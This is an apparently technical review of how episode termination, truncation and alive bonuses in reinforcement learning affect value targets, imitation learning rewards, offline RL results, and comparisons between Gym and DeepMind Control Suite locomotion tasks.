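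Only one step in a thousand on HalfCheetah has the wrong target, but these steps can have a large effect because their errors would be many times larger than the others and the network is trained to minimise squared error. TD3 trained on batches of 100 stored steps here, so only about one batch in ten would contain such a step.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow velocity commands over slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Each copy took 24 steps between policy updates, while episodes had a time limit of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

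Many PPO programs avoid the problem by assuming that an episode never times out, or times out only on the last step before an update. That assumption fails here because one episode spans about 42 updates. If no robot fell, roughly a hundred would time out during each round of data collection.

When an episode timed out, Rudin and colleagues added the estimated value of future rewards to the last reward. This greatly reduced the error of the value estimates and raised the total reward by about 10 to 20% on both flat and rough ground, though the robots could also learn to walk without this change. The comparison covers a single robot, and the gain would depend on how often episodes time out and how much reward is still to come when they do.

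These experiments show a consistent and sometimes large benefit from distinguishing termination from truncation, but none of them compares it with the benefit of other implementation details, such as how the code scales the observations. They therefore do not establish the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that this distinction is the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning.

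### From one "done" flag to two

OpenAI Gym made it easy to treat a time-out like a fall. After each step, it returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and a dictionary of extra information. The flag was true whenever the environment needed a reset. Only the dictionary showed whether the time limit was the cause, and the Farama Foundation found that many programmers didn't know to look there. Their code multiplied the next state's value by (1 − done), which set it to zero after both falls and time-outs.

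The foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022, and only the one from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled time-outs correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returned a discount factor instead of a "done" flag. The factor is 0 after a real ending and positive after a time-out, so the calculation is automatically correct.

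In mid-2022, Gym's *0.25.0 Release notes* stated that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect for this reason. Gym's maintainers replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", which became the default that September, according to Gym's *Release notes for v0.26.0*. Gymnasium started as a copy of that version and has kept both flags. The correct target multiplies the next state's value by (1 − terminated), and "truncated" is used only to decide when to reset.

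The maintainers considered less disruptive changes, including a "done" flag that also carried the reason for the ending and a discount factor like Google's. They rejected these partly because old programs would have kept making the mistake without raising an error. A program written for four return values fails when it receives five, so its author has to look at the code. They also rejected the discount factor because it belongs to the learning algorithm, and they wanted the library to describe only the environment.

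Two flags can also represent a robot that falls on exactly step 1,000. Both are then true, and the correct target is the last reward alone, because the robot earns nothing after the fall. The old format couldn't represent this combination, and according to Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, the code that translates between the formats keeps "terminated" in this case.

A time limit that is part of the task, as in the race with a fixed number of laps, is not a truncation. For such tasks, the foundation advises adding the time to the observation, as Pardo and colleagues do. Gymnasium provides a wrapper, a small add-on to the environment, that adds the current step number to the observation. This works as well as the remaining time as long as the limit never changes.

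Some endings that depend on the robot's position are harder to classify. They count as terminations under the definition from Towers and colleagues, but the foundation's explanation of the flags gives a robot leaving its permitted area as an example of truncation, because the boundary may be a physical restriction rather than part of the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) deliberately treats emergency stops as truncations. An expert supervises a robot and triggers a stop when needed, which ends the episode. If the stop counted as a termination, the robot would lose all its future reward, and this loss would outweigh every other part of the objective.

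### Errors that remain in 2025 and 2026

The new flags record why an episode ended, but bootstrapping also requires the right final observation. Most training code runs many copies of an environment at once and resets each copy automatically. In Gymnasium before version 1.0, a copy reset itself on the same step as its episode ended and returned the first observation of the next episode. The true final observation was in the dictionary of extra information. A program that bootstrapped from the returned observation would give a hopper at full speed the value of one that had just started.

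According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, programs for algorithms such as PPO often skipped the extra calculation of the final state's value to save time, assuming that episodes only terminate and never time out. The details are easy to get wrong, and even the notes give one name for the stored final observation while their sample code looks for it under another.

Version 1.0, released in October 2024, moved the reset to the following step, so the final observation arrives normally. The next call only resets the environment and ignores the agent's action. If the training program stores this call as an ordinary step, the robot appears to jump from the end of one episode to the start of another.

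Some users needed the old behaviour, so version 1.1 offered both, and added a mode in which the program resets each copy itself. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, warns that training code must be written for one particular mode, and that outside projects may not support all of them. In version 1.1, several of Gymnasium's own wrappers, including the one that rescales observations, did not work with the same-step mode because they missed the final observation. Towers also notes that programmers can choose not to bootstrap at time limits and accept the resulting error in the value estimates.

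The problem is more awkward for PPO than for TD3 or SAC. TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored data. That data usually includes the next observation for each step, so the final state is available if the program saved it correctly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at real endings as "standard off-policy practice".

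PPO implementations usually store steps in sequence and take the next state's value from the next entry. After a time-out, that entry belongs to a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU routines for these calculations, therefore requires the program to supply the final state's value separately. gxm, a small environment library, returns a second observation from before each reset for the same reason, according to *Design Decisions* in its documentation.

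*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets training episodes run past the nominal limit. Rewards beyond the longer limit are still missing, but discounting has made them small by then. For a hopper that earns 3.8 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, the error at step 1,000 falls below 1 point if the episode runs for about 590 extra steps. This avoids the bookkeeping but makes a full episode more than 50% longer.

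These documents cover how the simulator connects to the training code, so they don't show which popular training libraries now handle truncation correctly. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Stable-Baselines ignored the distinction between truncation and termination, while the PPO in OpenAI's Spinning Up, a teaching library, handled it by counting the steps itself. Neither finding shows how Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL or RLlib behave in 2026, and a single library may handle truncation differently in PPO and SAC.

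Finding differences between implementations by reading their code is slow. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes how researchers traced the differences between well-performing PPO implementations by inspecting each one by hand, correcting every inconsistency and rerunning the tests.

A very small task can reveal the main error faster. For example, the task could have a single state, a reward of 1 on every step, no termination and a time limit of 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a program that bootstraps at the limit should learn a value of 100. A program that treats the limit as a termination will learn a value below 10, because the total reward in each episode is only 10 before discounting.

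This test misses a program that bootstraps from the first observation of the next episode, because every observation is the same. To catch that error too, the first step of each episode can have its own observation and a reward of −50. The correct value of the later steps is still 100, but a program with one-step targets that makes this error will estimate about −405.

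## Can termination alone teach the task?

Ending the episode when a hopper falls can teach it to stay upright, even if every step earns the same reward. It can't teach hopping by itself, because a hopper that stands still stays up just as long. Hopping has to be learned from something else, such as recordings of a robot that already hops.

This matters most in research on learning without a reward formula, where an agent has to work out the task from an expert's example, a person's judgements or a fixed set of recordings. Researchers often test these methods on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where ending the episode when the agent falls already reveals part of the task. A good score may therefore owe less to the method than it seems to.

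### A learned score in place of a reward

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's behavior from recordings. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a widely used method, trains two neural networks against each other, a policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability D that a given state and action come from the expert's recordings and not from the learner. The policy's reward on each step rises with D, so the policy improves by becoming harder to tell from the expert.

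Researchers have used several formulas for turning D into a reward. The table shows the three most common, with natural logarithms.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three formulas give more reward for expert-like behaviour, but the sign of the reward matters because the usual code gives zero reward after termination. The positive formula therefore works like an alive bonus that the agent collects even when it behaves nothing like the expert (*survival bias*). The negative formula gives the agent an incentive to end the episode quickly (*termination bias*).

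### A constant score keeps a hopper on its feet

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could learn from the positive formula with no information about the expert. They froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every state and action, which gave the agent a reward of 0.69 on every step. By the formula for alive bonuses, this is equivalent to a penalty of 69 for falling at a discount factor of 0.99. The agent scored about 1,000 under Hopper's real reward, roughly a third of the expert's score.

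A standing hopper also scores 1,000, so the agent had probably learned to stand, and the constant reward gave it no reason to do more.

The agent also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions. This comparison favours the constant reward, because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings to make imitation harder. They say cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is trained on the complete recordings. Still, an imitation method may score 1,000 on Hopper without having learned anything from the expert.

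### When the expert wants to finish

The positive formula causes trouble when the expert aims to end the episode, such as by reaching a goal. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from one ordinary state, A, to another, B, and then to the goal. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of recordings. The move from A to B makes up half of both, so D is 0.5. The move from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves from B to A, so D is 0 there. With the positive formula and γ at 0.99, the two routes earn

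direct: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

with a detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more even though the discriminator correctly classifies the move back to A as the learner's. The direct route earns more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far lower than usual.

The same problem appeared when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People supplied 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. The agent completely failed to imitate them when it used the positive formula and received zero reward after termination.

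### Letting the demonstrations score the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the absorbing state has a value of zero. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds the absorbing state to the recordings of both the expert and the learner. Each observation gets an extra number that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 in all other states. The rest of the observation is set to 0 in the absorbing state. The discriminator then scores the absorbing state like any other state.

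If the expert hopper never falls, its recordings contain no absorbing states. Only the learner's recordings contain them, so D is low there, and the agent keeps receiving the resulting low reward after a fall. On the block-reaching task, the expert's recordings do contain the absorbing state, so D is higher there and the agent has a reason to finish. The demonstrations thus determine whether ending the episode is good or bad, and the designer doesn't have to choose a reward formula with the right sign. DAC quickly learned the arm tasks on which the positive formula had failed.

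On the MuJoCo tasks, with four demonstrations and ten random seeds, DAC outperformed GAIL on every robot within a million steps. Across tasks, it needed about a tenth as much interaction with the simulator. Most of that gain is probably unrelated to absorbing states, because DAC also learns from stored steps with TD3, whereas the GAIL versions used algorithms that discard old data. A more direct test used TD3 throughout and compared runs with and without the learned absorbing reward, using the reward formula that can take either sign. From the resulting learning curves, Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that even this formula needs the absorbing state, because otherwise agents may end episodes early.

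They trace this to the start of training, when an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert and most scores are therefore negative. If D is 0.1 on every step, continuing for ever has a value of about −220 at γ = 0.99, while falling has a value of 0. They report that learners commonly end the episode early to avoid the penalties instead of imitating the expert. Deliberate falling is hard to find in experiments with hand-written rewards, but learned rewards make it much easier to produce because nobody checks their sign.

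### Is a score with both signs enough?

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue that the either-sign formula, which they call *neutral*, solves the problem without an absorbing state. They consider a perfect discriminator. If it gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other, an agent does better by looping than by finishing whenever γ is above 0.618. If it gives −R instead of 0 for non-expert moves, each loop loses at least as much reward as it gains, so finishing is always better. Stopping early with a non-expert move is also worse than following the expert to the end.

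They also object that DAC has only one absorbing state. If a task can end in success or failure, both endings lead to that state, and DAC's learned reward can't distinguish them.

They tested this on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends it, but the agent should open the red one first. In DistShift, it ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table shows the share of successful episodes over three seeds with 20 episodes each.

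| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

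The agents trained with a constant reward received no information from the expert. With a constant negative reward, the agent solved Empty every time, because the task is just to end the episode. It also did fairly well on DistShift, where only one of the two ways to end the episode is right. On GoToDoor, the paper's text gives a success rate of 0.25, but its table gives 0.38. The paper attributes the 0.25 to chance, since the agent heads for the nearest door and one door in four is red.

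With learned rewards, the positive formula failed almost completely, and its episodes ran until the time limit. The gap between neutral and negative rewards is less certain, at about 58 versus 56 successes in 60 episodes on GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC without stored data, so its row doesn't show how the original would have done.

None of the five tasks requires the agent to stay alive as long as possible. The ranking of the formulas reverses on walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas using PPO, five expert recordings and five random seeds. The table shows four of them on a scale where the expert scores 1.

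| Reward formula | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), positive | 1.007 | 1.069 | 1.101 | 1.101 |
| log D, negative | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.014 | 1.104 |
| log D − log(1 − D), neutral | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.014 | 1.105 |
| e^D, between 1 and 2.72 | 0.562 | 0.243 | −0.008 | 1.107 |

HalfCheetah, which never terminates, serves as an unplanned control, and all four formulas matched the expert on it. On the three robots whose episodes end at a fall, the negative and neutral formulas failed completely. Their scores were identical to three decimal places, which suggests that both led to the same behaviour, presumably falling at once. If the discriminators had been bad at recognising expert behaviour, the HalfCheetah scores should have been poor too.

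The last formula is always positive but did badly on the three robots. It gives at least 1 per step for any behaviour and at most 1.72 more for perfect imitation, so it resembles an alive bonus that is too large for the rest of the reward. Wang only suspects, however, that this guaranteed reward harms early learning.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, and termination bias more common. The study's six tasks can't settle the claim about survival bias, since none of them is mainly about finishing quickly. The neutral formula also doesn't always fail. On BipedalWalker, it did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, while the negative formula failed with both. Jena and colleagues' proof assumes a perfect discriminator and an agent that can already make expert moves, which a hopper can't do at the start of training.

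### Two tiny tasks that reveal the bias

A task with three states can show whether an implementation is biased toward continuing or ending episodes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) adapts an example from Kostrikov and colleagues into two such tests. The agent moves from the first state to the second, where it can go back or enter a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should go back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should enter the terminal state as soon as it can.

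Freire and colleagues trained three public implementations of GAIL on recordings of an optimal policy, with 15 seeds each. The versions from Stable Baselines and from *imitation*, an open-source imitation-learning library, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Justin Fu's version did the reverse. A researcher who tested only on tasks that reward survival would conclude that Fu's version was broken and the other two were sound, even though all three implement the same algorithm.

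An implementation has to pass both tests, because a biased one will pass the test that its bias favours. The tests reveal the direction of the bias but not how much it would affect a hopper, whose behaviour also depends on what the discriminator has learned.

### Good hopping from wrong rewards

An agent can also learn the effect of the fall rule from recordings, without acting in the simulator during training. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah from D4RL, a standard collection. They trained policies on three versions of the data, with every reward set to zero, replaced by a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign. They scored the policies with the true reward.

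The table gives results for ATAC, one of five algorithms they tested, averaged over ten seeds. An expert scores about 100 on this scale.

| Recordings | Average score of the recordings | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zeros | ATAC, random numbers | ATAC, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, middling policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
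| Hopper, mixture of policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, middling policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, middling policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, middling and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium-quality Hopper recordings, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true one, and the policies scored about twice as high as the recordings they learned from. Even reversing the reward's sign, which penalizes standing and moving forward, made little difference. Dividing each score by the average episode length shows why.

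| Hopper, middling recordings | Score | Average episode length | Score per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings themselves | 44.3 | 457 | 9.7 |
| Cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 9.9 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 | 10.5 |
| ATAC, zeros | 94.0 | 1,000 | 9.4 |
| ATAC, reversed sign | 91.5 | 998 | 9.2 |

These policies all hop at about the same speed and differ mainly in how long they stay up. Training on zero rewards produced a hopper that moves slightly slower than the recorded one but almost never falls. Training on the true reward produced a faster hopper that falls more often.

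### How a recording can teach an agent not to fall

An offline algorithm can't try actions that are missing from its recordings, so many of these algorithms assume those actions would turn out badly, an approach called *pessimism*. When a recorded hopper fell, its episode stopped, so the data contain nothing after a bad stumble. A pessimistic algorithm gives the position in such a stumble a low value. A position in the middle of a long run has hundreds of recorded steps after it and keeps a higher value. The algorithm therefore favours long runs over short ones.

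Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves approximately as if it were maximising the recorded reward under the constraint that it never leaves the states and actions that the data cover. If every reward is zero, only the constraint guides its behaviour.

The smallest example is a grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings in which the agent touches lava end early, the others continue to the time limit, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. An algorithm that penalizes rarely recorded moves found the key with each of the three wrong rewards. Behavior cloning failed because it copied the bad recordings along with the good ones.

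Staying within the data helps only if the data mostly show the right behaviour. In the medium-quality Hopper recordings, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, which Li and colleagues call a *length bias*. HalfCheetah's recordings have no such bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. With wrong rewards, ATAC did no better than cloning on the medium-quality HalfCheetah recordings, and it did much worse than with the true reward on recordings that mixed medium-quality and expert runs. This difference between Hopper and HalfCheetah is good evidence that variable episode length, and not pessimism alone, raised the Hopper scores.

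A policy can learn to survive without learning to hop. After training on the mixed Hopper recordings with the reversed reward, another pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test but scored 31.0. That is about the score for standing still, which is almost certainly what the policy did. ATAC's score of 30.5 on the random recordings, with episodes of 959 steps, fits the same explanation. Training on the middling recordings produced hopping because they contain little else.

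### What the wrong-reward experiment leaves open

These agents never received the termination signal. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every step on which Hopper or Walker2d fell. Keeping those steps would have added an absorbing state to the data, and an agent could then have stayed within the data by falling. The agents' information about termination came from where the recordings stopped. The experiment therefore shows that early termination can leave information in a dataset even after the rewards and termination signals are removed, but it doesn't measure the effect of the signal itself.

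Deleting the falls also complicates the results of two other algorithms, IQL and CQL. On expert Hopper recordings with the true reward, CQL scored 101.2 with the falls included and 0.6 without them. With zero rewards it scored 0.7, so the wrong reward can't have caused the low score. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become less stable when no episode ever ends. With the true reward, ATAC and PSPI mostly did about as well without the falls as with them.

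The experiments with "wrong" rewards also used the true reward to choose settings. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that control the degree of pessimism, kept the one with the best true score, and then ran ten new seeds with it. This selection can't teach an agent to hop, but it requires the true reward, so the published scores are probably somewhat better than someone without that reward would get.

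Termination can also mark success in recorded data. Li and colleagues ran similar tests on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, changing the simulator so that completing a task ended the episode with a terminal signal, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. On inserting a peg, ATAC with zero rewards succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 58% for cloning. On opening a drawer, it succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 88% for cloning, though ATAC with the true reward also did worse than cloning there. Li and colleagues note that the original tasks, in which every recording lasts 500 steps and has no terminal signal, would not generally favour success in this way.

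The same length bias is likely wherever people stop a robot before it has an accident. The 2026 paper *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* treats emergency stops as truncations, but this wouldn't remove the bias from a fixed dataset. The recordings would still end at the same places, and a pessimistic algorithm would presumably still learn to avoid those places.

### Removing the clue

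The most direct way to keep termination from revealing the task is to give every episode the same length. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted agents to learn only from people's choices between examples of behaviour. They removed variable-length episodes because they found that the rules for ending an episode carried information about the task even when the agent couldn't observe the reward.

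"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced the fall rule for the Gym robots with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent had to learn this penalty, like the rest of the reward, from human comparisons of its behavior. For Atari games, the paper hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play looked like one endless episode.

The two versions remove different things. Without a fall rule, a robot can again spend much of its training on the floor. The Atari games still restarted after each loss, and restarts alone can help an agent learn, as Wan and colleagues found with random resets.

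Freire and colleagues tested preference learning on episodes that end early, using an implementation that compares segments of equal length. In the EarlyTerm tasks every step has the same reward, so any two such segments are worth the same, and comparing them gives no information. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and depending on the seed, the agent either became an expert or did no better than chance. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would have revealed whether survival was good or bad.

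When episodes have a fixed length, the sign of a learned reward stops mattering, as Wang's HalfCheetah results show. But Hopper without its fall rule is a different and probably harder task, so its scores aren't comparable with the usual ones. Freire and colleagues warn that termination bias can seriously distort evaluations on variable-length tasks. Two of them, Gleave and Toyer, helped write the *imitation* library, whose version of GAIL was biased towards survival in their own tests.

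Researchers who keep the standard tasks can measure the leak instead. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on the wrong rewards as well as the right one. They summarise the result as

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward)

With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's value is about 12 on the medium-quality Hopper recordings and 1.7 on the HalfCheetah recordings that mix medium-quality and expert runs. A high value means that the algorithm can do well on that dataset without using the reward, so a good score is weak evidence that it is good at maximising reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' frozen discriminator can provide the same kind of check in imitation learning. On Hopper, a method has to score well above 1,000 before its result is evidence that the agent learned anything from the expert.

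## How did these choices skew comparisons between algorithms?

An algorithm that beats another on Gym's Hopper task often doesn't beat it on the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, even though both tasks use the MuJoCo simulator. This is partly because the two tasks have different rules about falling.

### Three Hoppers, three rankings

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran three reward-based algorithms with 30 random seeds on three versions of the task: Gym's standard Hopper, the same Hopper without early termination, and DeepMind's Hopper. SAC learns only from steps actually run in the simulator. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) trains SAC mostly on predictions from neural networks that learn to predict the simulator's next state and reward. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learns from predictions, but of a compressed description of the robot's state.

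The results appeared as plots without a table of final scores, so they are easiest to give in words.

| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without early termination | DeepMind Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | about the same score | learns, but struggles |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same score | no reward |

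Learning from predictions, as MBPO and ALM do, appears to help on the standard Hopper task. On DeepMind's version, SAC learns something while MBPO and ALM do not. SAC still struggles there, as do other algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues knew of recent ones that reached roughly 500 points out of a possible 1,000. They kept each algorithm's settings the same on all three tasks, and moderate tuning did not fix MBPO or ALM on DeepMind's version.

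Voelcker and colleagues reject the idea that early termination explains most of the gap between the Gym and DeepMind suites. Their view is convincing for ALM, which coped without termination in Gym and failed only on the DeepMind task, but less so for MBPO, which struggled once termination was removed, even though the robot, the physics and the forward reward stayed the same.

Voelcker and colleagues also don't say what happened to the alive bonus when they switched termination off. If a fallen hopper kept receiving it, the bonus would no longer have discouraged falls.

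### What separates the two Hoppers

Only some of the differences between the suites concern survival. The table combines the lists in Voelcker and colleagues' paper and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024).

| Feature | Gym Hopper | DeepMind Hopper | Concerns bonus or termination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying up | 1 point per step, at any speed | none on its own | yes |
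| After a fall | episode ends | episode continues to step 1,000, with a reward of 0 while the robot is down | yes |
| Size of the reward | no upper limit | between 0 and 1 per step | no |
| Body | three driven joints | an extra link in the torso and a fourth driven joint | no |
| Joints | higher damping | lower damping | no |
| Simulation | smaller time steps, fourth-order Runge-Kutta method | semi-implicit Euler method | no |

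Alive bonuses and early termination reinforce each other in early training. The DeepMind task has no early termination, so an untrained hopper spends most of its time on the floor. The task also gives no bonus before the fall, so the training data contain very little reward to learn from.

The rules also affect how progress shows up in the score. A hopper that only stands gets a low score of 1,000 in Gym but roughly zero on DeepMind's hopping task, which gives almost no reward to a robot that isn't moving. This difference can't explain the results of MBPO and ALM, though, because they matched SAC on Gym's Hopper. SAC solves that task, so they must have learned to hop there.

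### Skills that turned into poses

Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), an algorithm that uses no task reward. It trains one policy to perform different skills, 20 in this case. A discriminator network, like those in imitation learning, predicts from the robot's state which skill the policy is performing. The policy's reward is higher when the skill is easier to identify.

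"Diversity Is All You Need" reported that DIAYN learned a variety of dynamic movements on Gym's Hopper. On DeepMind's Hopper, Voelcker and colleagues found that nearly every skill they displayed moved straight into a fixed pose and held it from about step 50 or 100 onward. The poses were mostly distinct, such as folded forward or lying on its back, so the algorithm was doing well by its own measure, which rewards skills that are easy to tell apart.

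In Gym, most motionless poses would end the episode because they fall outside the permitted range of height and tilt, so skills have to differ in how they move. The rule that ends the episode when the agent falls probably produced much of the dynamic movement that seemed to come from the algorithm.

This evidence is visual and comes from eight skills in a single run. Voelcker and colleagues also didn't run DIAYN on Gym's Hopper without termination, so the extra joint and the other physical differences remain possible causes. But the mechanism is plausible, and they sensibly conclude that early termination is part of what makes DIAYN work and belongs in its description.

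### Predicted data that helps in Gym and hurts elsewhere

MBPO's trouble might have been specific to the Hopper robot. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared the algorithms on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six random seeds each. MBPO and ALM are Dyna-style algorithms, named after a 1991 design by Richard Sutton in which an agent learns a model of its environment and then trains on steps that the model generates.

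Their version of MBPO generates 400 imagined rollouts, each one step long, for every real step. Of the 256 steps in a training batch, about 243 are imagined and 13 are real. Without the imagined steps, the algorithm is SAC, so comparing the two shows whether the imagined data help.

In Gym, MBPO learned faster than SAC and finished with higher scores. On six of the 15 DeepMind tasks, MBPO never improved on an untrained policy, while SAC started learning right away. On the other nine, MBPO ranged from slower than SAC to level with it. The paper concludes, more strongly, that imagined steps consistently did harm on all 15. On the six hardest tasks, ALM also learned nothing with imagined steps and performed strongly without them, even though it builds on DDPG and explores differently.

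The text gives SAC one training update per real step and MBPO 20, but the table of settings lists 20 for both. If SAC made only one, the comparison would mix the effect of imagined data with the effect of more training on old data.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tested a series of explanations on the DeepMind tasks.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts badly | measure its error on stored steps | above 100% on the hopper tasks and above 25% on the other failed tasks, against well below 25% on all six Gym tasks |
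| The settings are wrong | 174 combinations on two tasks, 441 runs in all | none worked consistently |
| Any model error is too much | use the simulator itself as the model | learning began where it had failed completely, but there was no consistent gain over SAC on four of six tasks |
| Value estimates go astray | add layer normalization, which limits the network's outputs | estimates improved, but MBPO still didn't reliably beat SAC |
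| The model loses its ability to learn | reset it every 20,000 steps | no effect |
| The policy and value networks lose their ability to learn | reset them every 20,000 steps | MBPO beat ordinary SAC on two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |

The error measure divides the size of the mistake by the size of the correct answer, so a model that predicted zero for everything would have an error of exactly 100%. The learned model did worse than that on the hopper tasks, which helps explain why the policy failed to improve. Bad predictions were not the only cause, though, since SAC often kept up with MBPO in the perfect-model test, where MBPO had no prediction errors.

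### Was it the fall rule?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue in an appendix that early termination alone can't explain the gap, though they did not switch it on or off themselves. They rely partly on Voelcker and colleagues' result that ALM did not need it in Gym. They add that MBPO did fairly well on the two-legged walker in both suites, although only Gym ends the episode when the walker falls.

The walker's joints have the same damping and armature (a kind of added inertia) in both suites, so it is the closest thing to a comparison with the body held constant. Even so, MBPO beat SAC on Gym's walker and lost to it on DeepMind's, and ALM succeeded in Gym and failed in the DeepMind suite. Differences in joint damping can't explain that reversal, but the reward formula, the fall rule and the method of simulation still could.

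The effect of early termination may also depend on how scarce the reward is. Without termination, Gym's Hopper still rewards every bit of forward movement, whereas DeepMind's gives almost no reward until the robot is both upright and moving. ALM may be able to learn despite long stretches on the floor or despite scarce reward, but not both. Neither paper reports the obvious test of adding a fall rule to DeepMind's hopper. The evidence so far makes termination a likely cause of MBPO's trouble on Gym's Hopper, but its contribution to the wider gap is unproven.

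Other methods that learn from a model, including DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, do well on the DeepMind tasks. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3's developers didn't test it in Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues left TD-MPC2 out of their comparison because it might have needed substantial changes to handle episodes that end early. Researchers thus developed one group of methods on tasks where falls end the episode and another on tasks where they don't, so it is hard to tell from a method's results on its own group's tasks how it would compare with the other group.

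The problem went unnoticed for about five years. MBPO had around 1,000 citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had run it on the DeepMind suite. One reason is computing time. They estimate that the original code would take 104 days to run the six failed tasks on one graphics processor, while their faster version takes about four days.

### The same name in different versions of Gym

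The tasks have also changed within Gym and Gymnasium. The main changes since version 2 were these.

| Change | Robots | Concerns bonus or termination? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 2 and 3 with MuJoCo 2.0: contact forces always read zero | Ant, Humanoid | no |
| Version 4: contact forces left out of Ant's observations and reward unless the user asks for them | Ant | no |
| Version 5: no alive bonus on the step of a fall | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | yes |
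| Version 5: contact penalty works again | Ant, Humanoid | no |
| Version 5: both feet get the same friction (the right foot had about half the left's) | Walker2d | no |

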